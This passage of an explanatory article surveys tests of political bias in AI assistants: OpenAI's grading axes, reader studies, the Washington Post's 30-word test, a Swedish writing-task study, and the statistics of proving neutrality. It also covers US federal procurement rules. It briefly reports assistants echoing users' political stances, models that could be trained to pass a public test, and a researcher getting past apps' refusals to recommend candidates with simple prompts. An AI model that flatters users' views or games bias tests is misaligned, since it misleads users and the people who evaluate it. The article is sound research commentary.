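|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismisses the user's viewpoint, beyond correcting facts | Puts the user's word "invaded" in scare quotes |
| User escalation | Repeats and amplifies the user's political stance | "Yes, this invasion has to be stopped" |
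| Personal political expression | Gives a political opinion as its own | "I think the border should be more open" |
| Asymmetric coverage | Stresses one viewpoint when several are due and the user hasn't asked for one side | Lists the costs of immigration and none of the benefits |
| Political refusal | Declines a political question without a good reason | "I can't discuss border policy" |

The grader combined these into a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score zero, so zero is not a realistic target.

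The models showed little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions, and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions affected them more than charged conservative ones. When the models were biased, they mostly stated opinions as their own, covered one side more than the other or amplified the user's language. They rarely refused to answer or dismissed the user's view.

Including charged questions is a strength, because they can expose an assistant that agrees with whoever is asking. But the overall score doesn't show which side benefits. An assistant that agrees with everyone could get the same score as one that leans left with everyone, so readers need the results for each wording to tell the two apart.

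OpenAI also applied its grader to a sample of real ChatGPT conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all answers showed signs of political bias. Because "all answers" includes recipes and computer code, the rate among political answers could be much higher. If only one answer in a thousand were about politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 10% of the political ones. OpenAI left answers that rely on web search out of its test, so the test can't detect a biased choice of sources.

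### Letting readers judge

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans to judge slant instead. They put 30 political questions to 24 models, removed the models' names and had participants compare the answers in pairs. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 assessments, or 18 each.

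Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. Readers rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. Stanford's Graduate School of Business reports that readers saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

The Democrats' verdict is more persuasive, because people tend not to notice when an answer favours their own side. The questions were also mostly about values, so readers probably weren't just mistaking inconvenient facts for slant.

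When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, readers saw less slant, especially Republicans, and were more satisfied.

Hall says that people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party's views. Stray and colleagues' survey found a slight preference for the matching answers instead. The difference may come from the method, since Stray and colleagues' participants saw one answer per issue, while Hall's compared two, which makes it easier to see what one of them lacks.

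### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

The Washington Post reused the political scientists' questions in June 2026 but required much shorter answers, of at most 30 words and at the reading level of a 14- or 15-year-old (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

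GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the other models' shares of left-only answers: 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Gab's Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini gave both sides in the other 93% of its answers, and Claude in the other 57%.

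The Post asked each model every question five times to check that these results weren't due to chance. A small OpenAI model, which had agreed with the reporter in 98% of cases, sorted the repeat answers. The shares stayed fairly stable, but Google and OpenAI told the Post that they couldn't reproduce its findings.

Critics objected most to the word limit. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that virtually no real user demands a 30-word answer in simple language. Anthropic similarly said that Claude usually has more room for context. The objection is fair, because a model that would write "supporters say this, but opponents say that" in 150 words may keep only the first half when limited to 30.

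But the 30-word limit can't explain all of the slant, because Gemini had the same limit and nearly always included both sides. Westwood and his colleagues had used the Post's instructions with a longer limit, and their readers also rated OpenAI's models among the most slanted and Google's among the most neutral, though these were earlier models. The limit therefore probably exaggerated the slant but didn't create it. The Post could test this by asking the same models the same questions with limits of 30, 150 and 400 words.

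The Post's scoring also treats any mention of both sides as balance, so an answer that spends 25 words on one side and five on the other counts the same as an even split. An assistant that always gave both sides would get a perfect score, even though this would sometimes be false balance. For example, only Gemini offered an argument in favour when asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. The Decoder objects that on some of the topics, right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or human rights.

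### Writing tasks before the Swedish election

People also ask assistants to draft speeches, letters and social media posts. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested such drafts for bias before Sweden's September 2026 election. They combined 107 policy proposals, mostly from online voting guides, with 77 writing tasks. Each combination had a neutral, a positive and a negative wording, which made 24,717 prompts for each of six models and about 148,000 texts in all.

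A grader model labelled each text as only for the proposal, mostly for it, neutral, mostly against it, only against it, or a refusal. With the neutral wording, most of GPT's texts were neutral on 77 of the 107 proposals. Most of Grok's texts were entirely in favour on 50 proposals, and most of DeepSeek's on 38. No model wrote mainly against any proposal.

The proposals include both a wealth tax and lower income taxes, so being in favour doesn't mean being left-wing. The supposedly neutral wording may also have encouraged support. The researchers' example is a request for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", and a model that writes only in favour of the euro seems to be doing what it was asked. GPT may have been more neutral than the others partly because it was less likely to follow such cues.

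The models argued for a proposal between 83% and 93% of the time when the prompt called it a good idea, and against it at least 97% of the time when the prompt called it a bad one. They therefore differed much more in what they wrote by default than in what they wrote when the prompt took a side.

Bruinsma and colleagues also compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. They scored each text from +2 (only for) to −2 (only against) and averaged the scores for each proposal. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts only for, 1 mostly for, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 only against. Leaving out three refusals, its position was

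(2×11 + 1 − 17 − 2×20) / 74 = −0.46

The parties' positions were also between −2 and +2, but never 0. A model's distance from a party is the average gap between their positions on 97 proposals. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, at distances of 1.45 to 1.52, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents this as a sign that most of the models are centrist.

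The distances are weak evidence for that. Suppose a neutral model scores 0 on every proposal. Its distance from a party is then the average strength of the party's opinions. A party that chose "completely agree" or "completely disagree" on half the proposals and a milder option on the rest would be 1.5 away, while one that always chose the strongest option would be 2.0 away. The model would seem closer to the first party even if it shared none of that party's views.

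The results on single issues are more convincing, especially for Grok. It scored −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, while the other models averaged +0.83. On repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act it scored +1.92, while the others averaged +0.79. A tendency to support whatever the prompt proposes can't explain both results, because Grok opposed the first proposal and supported the second, taking the more conservative position each time. It was also more favourable than the other models to deporting dual citizens and to life sentences for teenagers.

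### Political quizzes and forced choices

Many earlier studies gave chatbots political quizzes, and Maxim Lott's website Tracking AI still does so every day, using tests such as the Political Compass. Quizzes are easy to run and repeat, but they measure little of what matters to users. People rarely ask an assistant whether it agrees with a statement about globalisation, and a model that ticks "agree" may still write a balanced essay on the subject.

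A single score can also hide opposite leanings that cancel out, as Grok's average did in Stray and colleagues' survey. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) conclude from their audit that tests with a single axis are insufficient. Brookings used quizzes to study Grok and other assistants, but calls the quizzes an imperfect proxy that oversimplifies people's beliefs.

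In an October 2026 study, Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the American midterms, telling them not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding". Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%. The political leaning of a district made only a limited difference. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

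Few voters will see such answers. Convovo tested the models through the interface for software developers. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026), the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to choose, although Parikh later got round the refusals with simple prompts and received largely the same recommendations. In the Princeton audit of people's own accounts, ChatGPT hardly ever recommended a candidate.

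A forced choice also makes a slight leaning look like a strong one. A model that finds the Democrat very slightly preferable in every race would choose the Democrat 100% of the time. The sources behind the choices may matter more to ordinary users than the choices themselves, since an assistant could rely on the same sources without recommending anyone. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and posts from X in 41%.

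### One topic in three tests

Suppose an assistant argues well for any side when asked, but when it isn't told which side to argue, it leans towards single-payer healthcare, in which the government insures everyone.

In a paired-prompts test, one user asks the assistant to argue for single-payer healthcare and another asks it to argue for private insurance. The assistant writes three paragraphs for each, with equally good evidence, so the grader finds it even-handed. Neither essay mentions the other side, which lowers the assistant's score for opposing perspectives but not its main score, for even-handedness.

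In the Post's test, it has to say in 30 words whether the United States should adopt single-payer:

> The United States should adopt single-payer health care. It would cover everyone, cut paperwork and end surprise bills. Most other rich countries already guarantee coverage and spend less per person.

The reporter marks this as left-leaning only. GPT-5.5 gave an answer of this kind, endorsing single-payer.

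In OpenAI's test, the question is neutral and has no word limit. The assistant now sets out both cases at similar length, including higher taxes and possible waits for treatment, but ends with "I think single-payer would be better". The grader flags personal political expression but not asymmetric coverage. If the user had asked why greedy insurers are allowed to kill people, and the assistant had agreed that insurers are greedy and left out the opponents' case, the grader would also have flagged escalation and asymmetric coverage.

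A journalist could accurately report that the assistant was even-handed, that it was left-wing, or that it was mostly objective but too willing to share its opinions.

The assistant could have passed the Post's test without more room:

> Supporters say single-payer would cover everyone and cut administrative costs. Opponents say it would raise taxes and end private plans many people like, and could lengthen waits for treatment.

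This answer is fairer to opponents and is probably the better one for a question of values. But it omits that most other rich countries spend less per person, which was the easiest statement in the first answer to check. The Post's scoring would reflect the gain in balance but not the loss of that fact.

### Why the results differ

The table shows how four developers' models did in three of the tests.

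| Developer | Paired prompts (2025) | Washington Post (2026) | Swedish writing tasks (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Fifth of six | Most one-sided | Most often neutral |
| Google | First | Most balanced | Neutral on 43 proposals, only in favour on 27 |
| Anthropic | Third and fourth | Both sides in 57% of answers | Neutral on 31, only in favour on 21 |
| xAI | Second | More right-leaning answers than any other model, but more left-leaning ones than right | Neutral on 9, only in favour on 50 |

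**Model version** is the most obvious explanation, since Anthropic tested GPT-5 and the Post tested GPT-5.5. Even tests that use the same model name may cover different versions, because some names point to whichever version is current. But results can also differ for the same version. Opus 4.8 was about as even-handed as Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's test, which probably means it scored in the mid-90s, yet it gave only the left-leaning side in 43% of its answers to the Post.

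**System prompts** probably account for part of that gap. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 with the instructions its app uses, which tell Claude to be even-handed. The Post replaced them with its own, which didn't mention balance. Tests without the company's instructions show how a model may behave in another business's product. To find out what users of the Claude app see, a tester would need to use the app itself.

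The task probably matters more. Anthropic's test mostly measures how well a model argues for a side the user has chosen, while the Post's measures which side it presents when the user hasn't chosen one. A model can argue very well for whichever side it is given and still heavily favour one side when it isn't given any. Most people who ask an assistant about politics probably want an explanation rather than a persuasive essay, so its default answer matters more to them.

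The tests also allowed different **answer lengths**, 30 words in the Post's test and several hundred in the Swedish study. This may help explain why OpenAI's model came out so one-sided in the Post's test and so neutral in the Swedish study.

The wording of test questions can change the results. OpenAI found little bias with neutral questions and more with charged ones, so a tester could make the same model look better or worse by changing the mix of the two. The Swedish prompts were mild, but many of them may have hinted at a particular answer.

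**The definition of bias** differs in every test. Suppose an answer gives four arguments for a wealth tax and one against. The Post would count it as presenting both sides, the Swedish researchers as mostly in favour, and OpenAI probably as asymmetric coverage. Anthropic's grader would first need to see the model's answer to the opposite request. Even graders with the same instructions can interpret them differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* infers that Claude gave more weight than GPT-5 to whether the two answers matched in substance and presentation.

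Most of these tests also define the sides as left and right, usually in American terms, so an assistant could do well in all the tests above and still show other kinds of favouritism. For example, Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026) reports a study by Meta's Oversight Board, which found that leading chatbots were far more willing to criticise democratic leaders than authoritarian ones.

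Results on single issues seem to hold up better than overall verdicts. The Post and the Swedish researchers both tested Grok 4.3, and it is hard to tell from their overall results whether it leans left or right. But both found that it leaned right on transgender rights. In the Post's test it gave only a right-leaning position, and in the Swedish test it took the more conservative side on both proposals about legal gender. Stray and colleagues' survey found that an earlier version of Grok leaned conservative on transgender athletes. A developer that wants to correct a slant should therefore look at the results issue by issue, because an average doesn't show which answers to fix.

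## Judging what the test results prove

When a test finds no political bias, the assistant may have no lean, or the test may have been too small to detect one. People reporting such tests often overlook the second possibility. For example, Chalmers University of Technology announced that the texts in the Swedish study "did not benefit any single parliamentary party". Its evidence was that the models' distances from the eight parties didn't differ significantly. Bastiaan Bruinsma, one of the researchers, was more careful and said only that it wasn't possible to say the models supported any party.

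*Do language models practice what they preach?* (2024), a study of gendered language, makes the mistake that Bruinsma avoided. The researchers tested whether each model's standard of good wording was closer to its progressive or its conservative style. Where the difference wasn't significant, they assumed that the model had no bias. But a significance test only measures how surprising the data would be if the model had no bias. Few results from a small sample would be surprising, so a biased assistant is more likely to pass when the tester asks fewer questions.

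### Showing that a lean is small

To show that an assistant doesn't lean, a tester needs an equivalence test, which reverses the burden of proof. The tester first decides how large a lean would matter (the margin, δ). The data then have to rule out a true lean of δ or more towards either side. In practice, the tester usually calculates a 90% confidence interval for the lean and checks that all of it lies between −δ and +δ. If any part lies outside, the tester can't claim that the assistant is neutral, even if a significance test found no lean.

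*Relative Bias* (2025), which applies equivalence tests to language models, bases the margin on how much a group of comparison models differ from one another. This is convenient, but the test can then show only that a model is about as biased as the others. If every model in the group leaned left by the same amount, a model with the same lean would pass and a neutral one would fail. A better way to set the margin would be to ask people on both sides, before anyone has seen the results, how large a lean they would object to.

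Anthropic's paired prompts show how much data an equivalence test needs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% on 1,350 pairs, which leaves 81 pairs in which one side got a better answer. The score would be the same whichever side was favored in those pairs. The table shows two ways the 81 pairs could divide, and one result from a larger test.

| Uneven pairs | Better answer for left / right | Probability of a split this uneven if there is no lean | 90% interval for the left's share |
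|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 41 / 40 | Over 0.9 | 41% to 60% |
| 81 | 50 / 31 | About 0.035 | 53% to 71% |
| 385 | 193 / 192 | Over 0.9 | 46% to 54% |

A split of 50 to 31 is evidence of a lean to the left, though not strong evidence, since an exact test gives a p-value of 0.045, compared with 0.035 from the usual approximation. A split of 41 to 40 is no evidence of a lean. Anthropic's headline score would be 94% either way. The company has released its prompts and grading criteria as the *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, so outsiders can run the test and count the split themselves.

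But a split of 41 to 40 doesn't show that the assistant is neutral, because it is also compatible with a true split of nearly 60 to 40. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, deals with this by giving the smallest margin that the data support. For 41 to 40, that is the distance from an even split plus 1.645 standard errors:

0.62 + 1.645 × 5.56 ≈ 9.8 percentage points

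The tester could therefore say that any lean among the uneven pairs is probably smaller than about 10 points, but not that there is none.

Fixing the split to within 5 points at 95% confidence takes

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385 uneven pairs

If 6% of pairs are uneven, that means about 6,400 pairs in all, nearly five times as many as Anthropic used. Even with that many, an assistant with no lean would pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin only about a quarter of the time, because its split would have to come out almost exactly even. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the tester would need about 860 uneven pairs, or 14,300 pairs in all.

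Few testers can do this, but they can describe a smaller test accurately. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) sets out an audit of claims that shrinking a model doesn't make it worse. If a test was too small to support such a claim, the audit labels the claim "underpowered for its own assertion" without calling it false. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) similarly advises people who look for bias in a model's internal workings to decide first on the smallest effect of interest, work out how much data it requires, and report a null result from a smaller sample as underpowered.

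The conclusion also depends on what the tester measures. A split of 50 to 31 is a difference of 19 pairs, or 1.4% of all 1,350, with a 90% interval from 0.3% to 2.5%. A tester who had set a margin of 3% of all pairs would conclude that this assistant was close enough to neutral, while one who looked only at the uneven pairs would conclude that it leaned left. Both choices are defensible, but a developer that chooses after seeing the results can pick the conclusion it prefers.

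### Related questions and misleading averages

All these calculations treat each pair as separate evidence. But Anthropic's test has an average of nine pairs on each of its 150 topics, and an assistant that shortchanges one side in an essay on gun control will probably do so in a story about it too. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) has the same problem on a much larger scale, with about 2 billion data points. Almost any difference is statistically significant at that scale, so the paper averages the scores for each named entity before running a test. A political tester can average the scores for each topic in the same way. Adding new topics would then tell the tester more than adding prompts about the old ones.

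An assistant's political leanings on different topics can also cancel out, as Grok's did in Stray and colleagues' survey. An assistant that favours the left on every gun question and the right on every tax question could produce a split of 41 to 40. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of bias in how models handle requests that would shift power, therefore reports both a signed measure, which keeps the direction of a bias, and an unsigned one, which records only its size.

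Averages across users have the same weakness. The average effect of memory in the Princeton audit was tiny, but the effect was large in one example, where a Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy asked about Michigan's Senate race. The answer scored 0 with memory off, but with memory on it recommended the Democratic candidate and scored −3, the strongest possible lean towards the Democrats. Most people saw nothing like this, so an equivalence test on the average would have missed it.

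### A rate of one in ten thousand

OpenAI's estimate that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias needs similar care, because its meaning depends on how many answers are political. If 1% are, the highest possible rate among them is

0.0001 / 0.01 = 0.01

or 1%. If 5% are, the limit is 0.2%. OpenAI reported neither the share of political answers nor the size of its sample.

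The size matters because bias this rare is hard to measure. If a grader checked 30,000 answers and found no bias, the tester could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 0.01%. But if 1% of all answers are political, only 300 of those checked would be. Those 300 would be spread over abortion, taxes, policing and other topics, leaving far too few on each to show whether the assistant favours one side.

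The estimate also assumes that the grader catches every biased answer. If it misses half of them, the true rate is twice as high.

### When an AI model does the grading

Anthropic and OpenAI both used their own models as graders, and many people object that a model shouldn't grade its own work. It may give higher scores to answers in its own style. It has also probably learned the same idea of neutrality as the model it is grading, so it may miss whatever the developer missed.

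In response to the suspicion that Claude scores its own answers too generously, Anthropic had other models grade a sample of the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on whether a pair was even-handed 92% of the time, and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time. In a similar exercise, people agreed with one another only 85% of the time. This is a reasonable answer to the suspicion. Claude also gave Gemini and Grok slightly higher scores than it gave Claude models.

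However, graders often agree by chance when nearly every pair passes. Suppose two graders each pass 90 of 100 pairs, roughly the average across the six models Anthropic tested. If each failed 10 pairs at random, they would still agree on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). If they agreed on 92, they would both fail the same 6 pairs, and each would fail 4 that the other passed. So GPT-5 might have passed four of every ten pairs that Claude marked as uneven, and any verdict about which side an assistant favours depends on those uneven pairs.

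Anthropic also compared the overall scores that the graders gave each model. For even-handedness, the correlation between Claude's scores and GPT-5's was 0.86. This correlation depends heavily on a single model, because there were only six and Claude gave one of them, Llama 4, a far lower score than the rest.

Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the graders were correct, because two models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. Suppose an assistant gives the right a worse answer in 60 pairs and the left a worse answer in 40. If both graders catch 60% of the first kind and 90% of the second, each will report 36 of each kind. Their results would agree completely, but would wrongly show that the assistant had no lean.

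Anthropic's appendix reports that GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts and that its scores differed most from Claude's for Llama 4. When Anthropic read the answers, it found that GPT-5 had passed some pairs that Claude had failed. In some of these pairs, one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Such an answer might say only that the issue is complex and that people have different views. In others, both answers were helpful but one had better arguments and evidence.

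Claude's stricter reading seems better, since giving one side a vague answer withholds information from that side. But the disagreement may be partly technical. Claude graded by assigning probabilities, while GPT-5 wrote out a verdict, so Anthropic couldn't set the same pass mark for both.

A better check is to give the grader answers with known faults. A tester could remove two pieces of evidence from one answer in a well-matched pair and see whether the grader notices. Doing this equally often to each side would show whether the grader catches faults more often on one side than the other. The tester should also hide anything that could influence the grader. The judges in the Princeton audit, for example, saw the four answers to each question in random order.

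People's ratings are a useful second check, but they can also be wrong. According to Stanford's Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and his colleagues plan to study slant on questions where the facts are clear. Hall thinks readers may see bias in an assistant merely because it takes the tone of someone just stating facts. If they do, a developer that trained its assistant to satisfy readers would have a reason to make it hedge on settled questions.

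### What US federal buyers may ask for

Companies that sell assistants to the US government may have to show evidence of neutrality. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order issued in July, directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles".

- Truth-seeking requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
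- Ideological neutrality forbids a model to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), by White House budget director Russell Vought, tells agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must ask each vendor for its acceptable-use policy, a summary document such as a system card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. They may also ask for the system prompt, details of training and content filters, changes made to satisfy foreign regulators, and the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests. The guidance gives pairs of political prompts as an example of such a test.

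An agency could therefore ask for a result like Anthropic's 94%, but it doesn't have to, and the guidance sets no passing score. Neither the order nor the guidance sets a limit on how far a model can lean before it breaks the rules. Without that limit, a vendor can't prove that its model complies, and an agency can call almost any model biased if it asks enough questions.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages much of the government's purchasing, spent most of 2026 trying to turn the principles into a contract clause. It issued a first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March and revised it in June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) compare the two drafts in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. Will (2026) describes the final text in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.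 The clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19.

| Version | What the contractor had to do |
|---|---|
| March draft | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the system follows the principles, with DEI named as a forbidden dogma |
| June draft | Ensure that it follows them, with no mention of DEI |
| Final clause | Use "reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factually and acknowledge uncertainty |

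GSA softened the clause after receiving more than 75 comments. One trade group, quoted by Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, argued that contractors who only resell or operate someone else's model can't guarantee its neutrality. The final clause still lets the government run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording may change again.

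The Pentagon has followed the original order more closely. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that an October 20 memo calls compliance mandatory and gives buyers standard contract language to enforce the principles.

### Objections to the federal rules

Some critics say the rules are too vague to follow. In Will's report *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law, welcomed GSA's removal of most references to the principles and called the requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final clause is better balanced but could still help an administration push vendors towards its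 own politics.

Others say that the order is itself partisan. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* points out that the order defines bias partly by the government's own position on contested issues such as DEI. The order's account of DEI includes "the suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex", which people of any politics can object to. One of its examples is an image model that changed the race or sex of historical figures. But the account also includes the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which belong to one side of a live debate.

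If a user asks why wages differ between racial groups, an answer that never mentions discrimination leaves out a major viewpoint and the evidence for it. A cautious vendor might train its model to give such answers. The truth-seeking principle should prevent this, but the vendor would have to trust the agency to read the order that way.

In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that vendors can evaluate themselves. An earlier budget office memo required independent evaluation when agencies buy AI systems, but the new guidance doesn't mention it for language models. Users' complaints also go to the vendor, which decides whether to act on them. Agencies must revise existing contracts before extending them, but sooner only where practicable. Hickok's main example is Grok, which xAI agreed in September 2025 to supply for 18 months at $0.42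 per agency. A coalition that included her organisation warned the budget office that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, but the government kept expanding its use.

Government testing would replace the vendor's conflict of interest with the government's own. Under the June draft, GSA could test a model without warning and keep its questions secret unless it used the results against the vendor. Secrecy stops a developer from training its model to pass, but officials could also choose questions that make a disfavoured model look bad, for example by including more charged questions from one side than the other. GSA could mostly avoid this problem by publishing each set of questions after using it and writing new ones for the next round.

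### Evidence that would justify the claim

No single result can justify the statement "this assistant does not favour one viewpoint", but the following evidence together would, at least for the issues, countries and version tested.

- **An equivalence test with a margin published beforehand.** This rules out an average lean larger than the margin, which a small test could miss. It also stops a developer from choosing a margin to fit the results.
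- **Results for each issue, including which side did better.** These rule out leans that cancel out in the average.
- **Several kinds of task.** Testers should ask plain questions and charged ones as well as requests to argue for each side. This rules out an assistant that is even-handed only on request. They should also hold longer conversations, since Anthropic's test covers only single answers to short prompts.
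- **Graders that catch planted faults equally well on both sides, and ratings from readers on both sides.** These make it unlikely that the result comes from a blind spot that the graders share.
- **A check for omitted facts.** Graders should compare each answer with a list of required facts that reviewers agreed before the test. This rules out balance between two equally thin answers.
- **Tests on real accounts, with memory on and off.** These can detect an assistant that adapts its answers to the user's politics. They also test the product that people actually use.
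- **Outside testers who write new questions and can publish whatever they find.** A developer can train a model on a public test, even by accident, and can keep quiet about a bad result. Neither is possible if outsiders choose the questions and control publication.
- **A new test after every change to the model, its system prompt or its memory.** Old results may not apply to the current version. A commenter on *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* noted that, in one set of political quizzes, GPT-5.6 was the furthest left of all the models while the older GPT-4o was among the most moderate. Retesting is also the only reliable way for a vendor to meet GSA's seven-day deadline, because a company can't report an increase in bias that it hasn't measured.
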